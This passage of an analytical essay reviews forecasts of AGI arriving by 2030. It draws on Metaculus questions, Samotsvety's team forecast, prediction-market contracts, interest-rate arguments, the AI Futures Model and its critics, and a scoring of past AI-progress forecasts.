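The weak AGI question requires a single system, which rules out attaching a chess program to a chatbot but not fergusq's shortcut of training one existing model on exactly these tests. Metaculus users don't seem to expect superintelligence to follow weak AGI immediately. Their median estimate for the gap is 28 months, with an interquartile range of eight months to nearly ten years.

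Metaculus's main question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, can also resolve without a demonstration, so no robot has to assemble the model Ferrari. A confident, credible statement from the developers that their system could meet the conditions is enough, as is a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts he picks. The official date is when somebody first described the system publicly, which could be months before the committee votes.

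In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, traders bet on whether the AI that settles the Metaculus question will be AGI in the market creator's opinion. In spring 2026 the price implied a 76% chance that it won't be. Only seven people had traded, so this is very weak evidence, but 80,000 Hours has much the same doubt.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria." He puts more hope in AI forecasters, which now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. They can be given any question, so people could at least ask about a better milestone. It is still unclear how well their skill carries over to highly unusual questions such as whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

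### Where Samotsvety's 28% comes from

The forecasting team Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, though it is often quoted as giving 28%. Samotsvety (2023) averaged the answers of eight members who met on 21 January 2023. Their probabilities for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, and their median years from 2034 to 2060. The average year by which they gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving was 2026, and the average year for a 50% chance was 2041.

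The 28% appears in a comment under the forum version of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023). David Atkinson, who was adding the forecast to a literature review for Epoch AI, fitted a smooth curve to each member's answers and then combined the curves, which gave 28% by 2030 and 59% by 2050. A three-point difference between two reasonable methods is small, and it is much smaller than the disagreement within the team.

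Samotsvety's definition of AGI was looser than Metaculus's, although 80,000 Hours lists them as the same. The AI had to pass a Turing test with hostile judges, competing against people in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts, but it didn't need a robot. Samotsvety told members to follow the spirit of this definition, because an AI might become enormously valuable long before it could fool determined judges. One commenter worried that an AI might instead pass the test but have little economic effect because of regulation or cost.

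The 31% estimate includes the risk of a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan. The team thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without one, which would raise the estimate to about 37%. The team also warned that its track record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within a year, and that members who thought AI was important might have been more eager to take part.

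The forecast is now nearly four years old, and part of the period it covered has passed. If about 10 of its 31 percentage points belonged to the years up to 2026, and AGI as the team defined it hasn't arrived, the remaining 21 points out of 90 imply a 23% chance of AGI in 2027 to 2030. This calculation ignores everything learned since the forecast, which predates GPT-4, and almost all of that evidence is a reason to go higher.

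### What the markets pay out on

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 44 cents looks like a 44% chance. The Information calls Kalshi and Polymarket the two biggest prediction markets. Around the end of 2025, prices on the two implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to come before 2036 as after.

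The crypto wallet Solflare displays Kalshi's contracts. Its *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives prices from spring 2026, and its *When will any company achieve AGI?* gives prices from June.

| Contract | What has to happen | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Kalshi, any company | A company officially says that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |

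Both contracts are bets on an announcement. For the first, OpenAI is also the source that verifies the outcome. The second excludes phrases like "AGI-like" and "near-AGI", but it covers "any company (public or private)", which on its face includes a start-up seeking publicity. That may be why its price for the end of 2030, 73 cents, is so far above Metaculus's estimate of about 50%, since someone could buy it at that price while thinking that real AGI is decades away.

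Polymarket's version for 2025 accepted an announcement by OpenAI "or an official representative of the company", according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 shows how a market's resolution can depend on such wording. As OpenAI's president he surely represents the company, but saying that the world is in the AGI era isn't quite saying that OpenAI has created AGI. The Kalshi prices above predate his remark and may have moved a lot since.

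Manifold has a series of markets on AGI itself. One of them, *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, requires that someone create and publicly announce an AI able to understand, learn and solve a wide variety of problems "much like a human being." This criterion is closer to what people want to know, but Chen and colleagues would say it has already been met, and Gary Marcus would disagree. The market's price was 5% in spring 2025.

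### From a price to a credence

Even with perfect wording, a price of 40 cents wouldn't mean that traders believe the chance is 40%.

The money is out of reach until the contract pays. For a trader who thinks the chance is 40%, a contract that pays in four years is worth 40 cents on average, but only in four years' time. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere and her stake earns no interest, it is worth

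0.40 × $1 ÷ 1.04⁴ ≈ $0.34

today. So she won't pay 40 cents for it. She won't bet against AGI either. The opposite contract, which pays if there is no AGI, costs about 60 cents when the first one costs 40, and by the same calculation it is worth only 51 cents to her. At these prices, betting on AGI makes sense for people whose credence is above 47%, and betting against it for people below 30%. Everyone in between does better with a savings account.

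A 40-cent price may therefore result from trading between two groups, neither of which believes the probability is 40%. Some exchanges pay interest on money in open positions, which removes most of the problem. An early announcement of AGI also helps traders who bet on it, because they are paid at once, while those who bet against it always have to wait until the end. Fees have the opposite effect, and a fee of 2 cents per contract would raise the 47% to 49%.

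AGI might also make the winnings worthless. Suppose the trader thinks that in a quarter of the futures with AGI she will be dead, or so rich that a dollar means nothing to her. The payout then has value to her in only 30 of the 40 percentage points she assigns to AGI, and the contract is worth about 26 cents today. This matters less for contracts on announcements, because a company would probably issue its press release, and the exchange would pay, before the world changed that much.

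Few people trade on these questions. Polymarket's 2025 contract attracted $358,000 in total from about 1,000 traders, while bets on the release of a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information. When trading is this thin, one stubborn trader can keep a price wrong, and anyone who corrects it may wait years to earn a few cents. Kalshi's any-company prices seem to be an example. They imply a 7% chance that the first announcement comes in 2029 but only a 2% chance that it comes in 2030. It is hard to see why the chance would fall so much, and the likelier explanation is that hardly anyone had traded the longer contract.

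Very low prices are the least informative. In late 2025, traders were selling the Polymarket contract for 0.1 cents. Someone sure that OpenAI would announce nothing could pay 99.9 cents to receive a dollar, a profit of 0.1% before any costs. Yarrow Bouchard's estimate of 1 in 10,000 would look the same on that market as an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

### What interest rates imply

The bond market doesn't have the problem of thin trading. In a 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether they expected the AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. Yet 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly wrong about it. An academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*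 (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), followed that November.

People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save too. In both cases lenders become scarce and demand more interest. A standard formula in economics puts this as

r = ρ + θg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

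Few investors would be certain of either outcome, so it helps to ask how much a mere chance of transformative AI would raise rates. In the extreme case, a bond is worth nothing to its owner if such AI arrives before the bond pays. If p is the probability of that and T is the number of years until the bond pays, the yearly interest has to rise by about −ln(1 − p) ÷ T:

| Chance that such AI comes before the bond pays | 5-year bond | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
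|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 points | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 5.8 points | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 13.9 points | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The five-year column is the most relevant to AGI by 2030. If investors gave a 50% chance to AI that makes money pointless within five years, interest rates would have risen unmistakably, and they haven't. A 10% chance would add only about two percentage points, which could be hard to separate from the effects of government deficits or worries about inflation. The bond market is therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't share the boldest forecasts, but it can't be used to distinguish scepticism from a 5% or 10% estimate.

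It also concerns a much bigger event than most of the milestones in this debate. Metaculus asks what world economic growth will be five years after AGI, and the median forecast among 35 forecasters is 7.4%. That would be extraordinary by historical standards, but money would still be well worth having, so an investor could expect AGI of that kind in 2030 and still accept a modest return on a ten-year bond.

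Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates depends on the kind of economic growth. More of the same goods would make an extra dollar less valuable. But if growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, they might save more to afford them, and rates could fall.

Another objection concerns the extinction half of the argument. People who fear doom might still save for the future in which they survive, because their choices make no difference otherwise, just as a card player in a losing position plays as if the one card that could save her is coming. This is a good answer to the claim that everyone would borrow and splurge. It is less convincing for ordinary savers, since someone who sees a 40% chance of never spending her pension has an obvious reason to put less into it.

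Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a reason to expect even higher rates. In his model, AI takes over workers' jobs, and the income goes to households in proportion to the wealth they hold when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, which pushes one-year interest rates to 10–16%, against about 3% without the competition. If he is right, the absence of such rates is stronger evidence that people don't expect this kind of AI soon.

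The market may also be wrong without anyone having much reason to correct it. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 could borrow cheaply for 30 years and wait for rates to rise. She makes money only if other investors come to agree with her while money still matters, which is the same problem our trader had with her AGI contract. Most professional investors also can't risk looking wrong for four years.

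*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains why beliefs about transformative AI should affect the prices even of assets with no direct connection to it, such as US Treasury bonds. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for this effect in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by examining US bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had convinced investors that transformative AI was closer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors came to expect less growth, or saw less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or an end to scarcity.

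The releases may have fallen short of investors' expectations, which could lower yields even if those investors took transformative AI seriously. The models in the test also came before useful coding agents and before AI had solved any major open problem in mathematics, so investors may react differently now.

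## Quantitative models and their authors' adjustments

Unlike bond yields and most survey answers, a quantitative forecast comes with its reasoning written out as a chain of assumptions, so readers can change one and see how far the date moves. The main example is the AI Futures Model, which estimates dates for several milestones, from the Automated Coder (AI that a leading company would rather keep than its software engineers) to superintelligence. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the first version put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had. Much of the change came from the team's lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

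### From task length to a date

The model's original method starts from the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks, then has AI systems attempt them. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long people need, not how long the AI takes. The Mythos preview mentioned earlier had a time horizon of about three hours at an 80% success rate.

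Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

A forecaster who extends the trend still has to decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. The authors aren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. Eli Lifland's requirement at the model's launch was 125 years. In comments to AI Futures Project, a physicist argued that ten years was plenty, because a programmer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming does only ten years of it in total. He suspected that even one month might be enough.

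The dates below are simple illustrations of what those choices would mean and don't come from the model. They start from three hours in May 2026 and assume a 135-day doubling time and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | If the doubling time stays the same | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.8 | Mid-2028 | Early 2028 |
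| 10 years | 12.7 | Early 2031 | Early 2029 |
| 125 years | 16.4 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2029 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | Early 2030 |

The last column assumes superexponential growth, in which doublings speed up enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The Automated Coder then arrives between 2028 and early 2030 under every requirement in the table. With a constant doubling time, it arrives before 2031 only under the one-month requirement. The shape of the curve therefore matters at least as much as the requirement, and a few years of data aren't enough to determine that shape.

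The physicist called superexponential curves "unphysical". He argued that any AI is a finite system, and that chess programs far beyond human level still don't solve infinitely long puzzles. Daniel Kokotajlo replied with a toy model in which AI is already ahead on short tasks, but people gain more from each extra hour and so overtake it on long enough tasks. As AI improves, it also gains more from each extra hour. Once it gains as much as people do, they never catch up at any task length, so its time horizon is infinite even though the AI is finite.

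The physicist answered that performance levels off when anyone works on a problem for long enough. Kokotajlo agreed, but found that the toy model gave the same qualitative result with curves that flatten. He also thought it reasonable to keep a plain exponential and lower the requirement, which the model lets users do. Another reader pointed out that a mouse could never do some of the things people can do, however long it had. If AI becomes able to do things that no person could ever do, human working time can't measure those abilities. This is a good defense of infinite horizons, but it doesn't show that the doublings will speed up before 2030.

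A reader also objected that METR had tested most models with a basic set of tools. The reader thought that better tools, perhaps built by the AI itself, would let the same model handle much longer projects. One author replied that METR had since tried other tools, including Claude Code, and was more confident in its results. The author still considered the concern valid and thought it would be reasonable to lower the requirement a little.

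### Coding speedup and revenue

In August 2026 the authors added two methods that don't use time horizons. Their favorite starts from coding speedup, the factor by which AI makes software engineers at AI companies faster. A speedup of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((speedup needed − 1) ÷ (speedup now − 1))

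Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speedup of 2 now, a speedup of 20 for the Automated Coder and a doubling time of five months. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. The other rows change one input at a time:

| Inputs | Months to go | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
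| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Speedup of 4 now | 13 | September 2027 |
| Speedup of 1.04 now (his rough lower bound) | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Speedup of 32 needed | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling, so people can disagree about it without disagreeing much about the date, which depends far more on the doubling time. This low sensitivity to the requirement is an advantage over time horizons, where the plausible requirements ranged from one month to 125 years.

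It also has the weakest evidence of any input. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. The part above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that speedup was growing more slowly.

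The authors assume that employees overestimate the speedup, but argue that this has little effect on the estimated doubling time unless the exaggeration has been growing. That holds if people exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, which cancels out. However, the first survey reported the median among people selected as the top 30 users of Claude Code, while the second, a later internal survey, reported a geometric mean.

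One reader asked how a speedup could show that a company no longer needs its programmers. If AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the other 5%, coding is 20 times faster, which meets Kokotajlo's requirement. But the company would finish nothing without its programmers, whereas without AI it would still work at a twentieth of the speed, so it would keep the programmers. In the full model, the authors assume that the share of coding tasks AI can do keeps rising until it reaches 100%. That is plausible in the long run, but it assumes that programmers become unnecessary instead of showing that this follows from the speedup.

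The revenue method links the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, or about a year's progress at the August rate. The authors expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year as their median. They then had to guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

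All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He had guessed at the inputs without working out the results in his head, so the agreement struck him and made him slightly more confident. It is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters would be, because he supplied the inputs for all three methods and each relies on the same projection of how fast AI will improve. The authors admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland looked at the simple speedup model's results before choosing his speedup inputs.

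### What the authors change by hand

The full model also includes growth in computing power and the effect of AI on research. Each author enters a range for every uncertain input, and thousands of simulated futures produce a distribution of dates. The author then adjusts this distribution for whatever the model leaves out, and only the adjusted version is the author's own credence.

Brendan Halstead's adjustment was the simplest. His version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought both too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%. He worried that AI's unreliable judgment or poor alignment might hold back coding even as its technical skill grew, and he wanted to allow for problems nobody had thought of. He also saw reasons to expect an earlier date. In preliminary tests, Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts at choosing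 which research to pursue, a skill called research taste.

Lifland had learned from experience to distrust his models. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger coding milestone, but his own median was 2030, which by August 2026 looked more accurate. He again set his date for the Automated Coder later than the new model's, but by a smaller margin because the team had tested this model more thoroughly. He also thought a shortage of training data might cause delays that the model didn't capture.

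Lifland adjusted the gap between the Automated Coder and TED-AI (top-expert-dominating AI) in the opposite direction. He shortened it because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His final dates can therefore be later than the model's for one milestone and earlier for another. Halstead shortened the longest gaps for the same reason, but in a random quarter of his simulations he also set a minimum of six months, in case research has unavoidable steps that a simplified model omits.

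Kokotajlo mostly kept the model's date, moving it one month earlier after comparing recent progress with *AI 2027*. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the Automated Coder, after adjustments:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
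| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The authors agreed that coding automation could come very soon, and their early dates are within five months of each other. They disagreed about what to expect if it didn't, which left their late dates 40 years apart. Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the May 2028 date he gets from the simple formula, which leaves out the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

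### The November revision

Those estimates were outdated three months later. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark score, up from about 15. METR estimated that the new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate.

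Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven pace that fast in November. All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. A company that preferred AI to the best human researchers would surely prefer it to its programmers too, so each author's median for the Automated Coder must be 2027 or earlier. The authors give a range of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028. An author at 65% has a median in 2027, while one at 35% has a later median.

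They dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | Median of February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
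| Extending the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress alone can feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |

The earliest date is the least convincing. The authors got it by discarding at least 96% of the simulations and keeping those that matched one estimate. This is the right way to update on a surprising result if the model is sound. But a result to which the model gave a probability of less than 4% also suggests that the model may be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations may match the November estimate for the wrong reasons. When the authors also required a speed of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. They looked for errors in the model but couldn't reach firm conclusions.

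Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed confidential material from METR's public report, and METR said this included most of the evidence it considered most useful for judging the main conclusions. A public curve supports the 1.9, but there is much less public evidence for the 80%, and so for the 1.7.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Until August, the authors were not all forecasting the same thing. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. They then decided that all their forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown was. The November forecasts make much the same assumption.

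If slowdowns can only delay AGI, a forecast of this kind is an upper bound on its author's unconditional probability. Suppose an author gives a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 if nobody slows down. She also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown, whatever the pace of progress, and thinks it would cut the chance of TED-AI to 10%. Her unconditional probability is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%

so quoting the 50% as her overall forecast would overstate it by 12 points. The bound applies only to her own beliefs. Someone who rejects METR's estimate could start from 20%.

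The inference can fail if rapid progress is what causes the slowdown. Here is an invented forecast for the end of 2028:

| | Rapid progress | Modest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this kind of progress | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of AGI if nobody slows down | 90% | 5% |
| Chance that someone slows down | 75% | 0% |
| Chance of AGI if they do | 60% | – |

If nobody would slow down no matter what happened, the chance of AGI would be 39%. Allowing for slowdowns, it is 30%, so 39% is a valid upper bound. But "assuming no slowdown" can also mean "if it turns out that nobody slowed down". In that case progress was probably modest, since rapid progress usually provokes a slowdown, and the chance of AGI is only 17%, which is not an upper bound on 30%. The August wording fits the first meaning better, and future wording should keep that meaning explicit because the same phrase can have either meaning.

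The bound also fails if governments speed AI up more than the model allows for. A slowdown in one country might prompt a rival to start a crash program, or a government might spend far more on computing power than the model projects. Halstead noted in August that the model's input data dated from December and that he had since come to expect more investment, so the model may underestimate the fastest feasible progress.

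The authors hope that their assumption proves false. They want companies to pause or slow frontier development, followed by an international agreement. If people take that advice, TED-AI may not arrive before 2028, but that wouldn't show that the forecasts were wrong.

### Why *AI 2027* was not a median forecast

The dates in *AI 2027* came before Kokotajlo and colleagues' medians partly because they wrote the scenario one period at a time. A scenario written this way tends to be fast, because at each step the most likely outcome is that nothing goes badly wrong. Suppose AGI needs five stages, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time and a 20% chance of slipping by one to five years. All five finish on time in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of futures. The on-time date is the most likely single date, but AGI comes later in the other two thirds. Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the launch,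 but according to Astral Codex Ten, the story stayed in 2027 because that was still his modal prediction and because "it would be annoying to change".

His early-2026 forecast for TED-AI, described earlier, had a mode of 2028 and a median of 2030. Several newspapers misreported how his views had changed by comparing one kind of summary with another. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* that made substantial errors. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old modal year with a new figure of a different kind, which made the change look much larger than it was:

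| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | Almost 4 years |

Articles also attributed the model's default display to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs. The website had calculated the displayed date by setting every input to its median and running the model once, so the date wasn't the median of any distribution. This method can give a very different date from the median of all the simulations. For example, suppose the doubling time could be 3.5, 5 or 15 months and the number of doublings 3, 4 or 10, with every combination equally likely. The median inputs give 5 × 4 = 20 months, but the nine possible products are 10.5, 14, 15, 20, 35, 45, 50, 60 and 150 months, and their median is 35.

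The confusion persisted until at least October, when Voss wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (2026) that Kokotajlo had revised his median in January from 2027 to 2034. His median for AGI was actually around 2030 before that revision and December 2030 after it. By October he had moved his dates earlier again.

### Inputs, and what coding ability predicts

In August the three authors ran the same model and got medians more than two years apart, so the answer depends mostly on the inputs, which are largely guesses. In a comment to AI Futures Project, one reader asked whether Lifland and Kokotajlo were mostly failing to persuade each other. Kokotajlo had written at the launch that the model clashed with his intuitions and that he was mostly deferring to it. Another reader who had seen this asked why anyone else should have confidence in his thoughts if he had none himself.

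A physician who commented took the opposite view, saying that doctors use models of a patient's prospects to support decisions without treating them as infallible, and value explicit assumptions that colleagues can test. That seems the better attitude, as long as nobody takes "May 2028" to be accurate to the month. Unlike a bare claim of "AGI 2027", the model lets a reader who thinks five months is too short a doubling time enter eight instead and get June 2029.

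Ramez Naam, a technology writer, disputes the measurements behind these forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 22 months at the 2025 pace. If real work lagged benchmarks by a constant 22 months, dates based on benchmarks would move just under two years later. The greater problem is that Naam also found the gap growing, so no fixed adjustment would correct those dates.

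Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) makes the most damaging case against the November revision. He had largely endorsed METR's findings at first, then changed his mind about what they implied.

Tadepalli thinks the authors give AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also want to give them more compute, so Tadepalli expects the added compute to matter about as much as the help from AI. If each accounts for half of the 0.9 increase over the historical rate, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.45 times that rate instead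 of 1.7.

Tadepalli also doubts the speedups that staff report. In informal polls, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to report how much faster AI made them, and the figure reached 12 times in October. Greenblatt's model explains most of the acceleration only if researchers work about seven times faster. Tadepalli calculates that a company with that speedup would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI, and he suspects that Anthropic's researchers wouldn't agree to this. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep current AI instead of returning to GPT-5.2. He converts this into a speedup of only about 1.3, far below seven, though this leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had already contributed.

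Lifland and colleagues partly answer his objection. They concede that self-reports may be too optimistic, and the method that extends those reports gives the latest date in their table. Their other methods rely more on benchmark trends or on Anthropic's records of what AI does. But the February 2027 date depends directly on the 1.7, so it is the most vulnerable to his objection.

Tadepalli also argues that even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, TED-AI may not soon follow, because AI may still fall short of experts in fields where success is hard to check and data is slow to collect. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report shouldn't change the mind of anyone who expected progress to stall after that. The authors assume that automated researchers would mostly solve such problems themselves. Nobody has automated AI research yet, so neither side has a precedent to cite.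 A reader who accepts Tadepalli's argument could give a high probability for the Automated Coder by 2028 and still give a low one for TED-AI by 2030.

Forecasters who agree about every benchmark can therefore still disagree about AGI by decades. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Ege Erdil co-founded. Some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, and others because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. Faster progress on coding benchmarks should shorten the first group's timelines a lot but barely change the second group's.

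### A model without the technology

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, the older model that Epoch AI's guide explains, takes almost the opposite approach and ignores what current AI can do. In its simplest version, each year since the field began in 1956 was a trial that could have produced AGI but didn't. If the chance in the first year was 1 in N, and n years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next m years is

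m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's central choice for N was 300. After 70 years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in 2027 to 2030 is then 4 ÷ (299 + 70 + 4), or about 1%. An N of 100 gives 2.3%, and an N of 1,000 gives 0.4%.

This model also has a guessed input, but even a tenfold change in it doesn't bring the result near the AI Futures Project's numbers. The formula counts only years, so it would give the same 1% if AI had made no progress since 1956, and it gives 2027 no more weight than a quiet year in the 1970s. Davidson therefore built other versions that count research effort or computing power, both of which have grown enormously. These helped raise his central estimate to 8% by 2036. The gap between that estimate and the AI Futures Project's forecasts comes mostly from evidence about particular AI systems, which Davidson deliberately left out.

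## How forecasts have scored and how far to revise them

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI by 2027 to 2030 yet, but many of the forecasters have also made predictions about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, and a good number of those have resolved.

### Forecasts for 2025

In a survey run by AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them came from AI Digest's followers on X and its newsletter. About three quarters claimed some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

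| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics with known answers | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
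| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's respondents forecast benchmark scores well, except in cybersecurity, but expected only about half the actual revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only about $19 billion.

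The survey's respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for AI autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The medians' average Brier score was 0.26 (lower is better), slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to tell whether the group was bad at forecasting these changes or unlucky.

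### Eighteen months of low forecasts

Todd looked at a longer period, up to October 2026, in which nearly everyone had been too slow. He drew on LEAP, a survey of AI researchers and company leaders' public statements, so the groups didn't all answer the same questions. He also graded the forecasts that he had made himself as a LEAP panelist:

| Todd's forecast | What had happened by October 2026 |
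|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon of 6 hours (at 80% success) by the end of 2026 | Seemed on track |
| AI helps with 12% of work tasks by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July |

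Todd considers the two benchmark forecasts clear misses and thinks the revenue forecast may be too high. He gives two reasons for the misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated every percentage point as equal, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The panel as a whole seems to have made the first mistake too. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long it would be at the end of the year, and the medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview.

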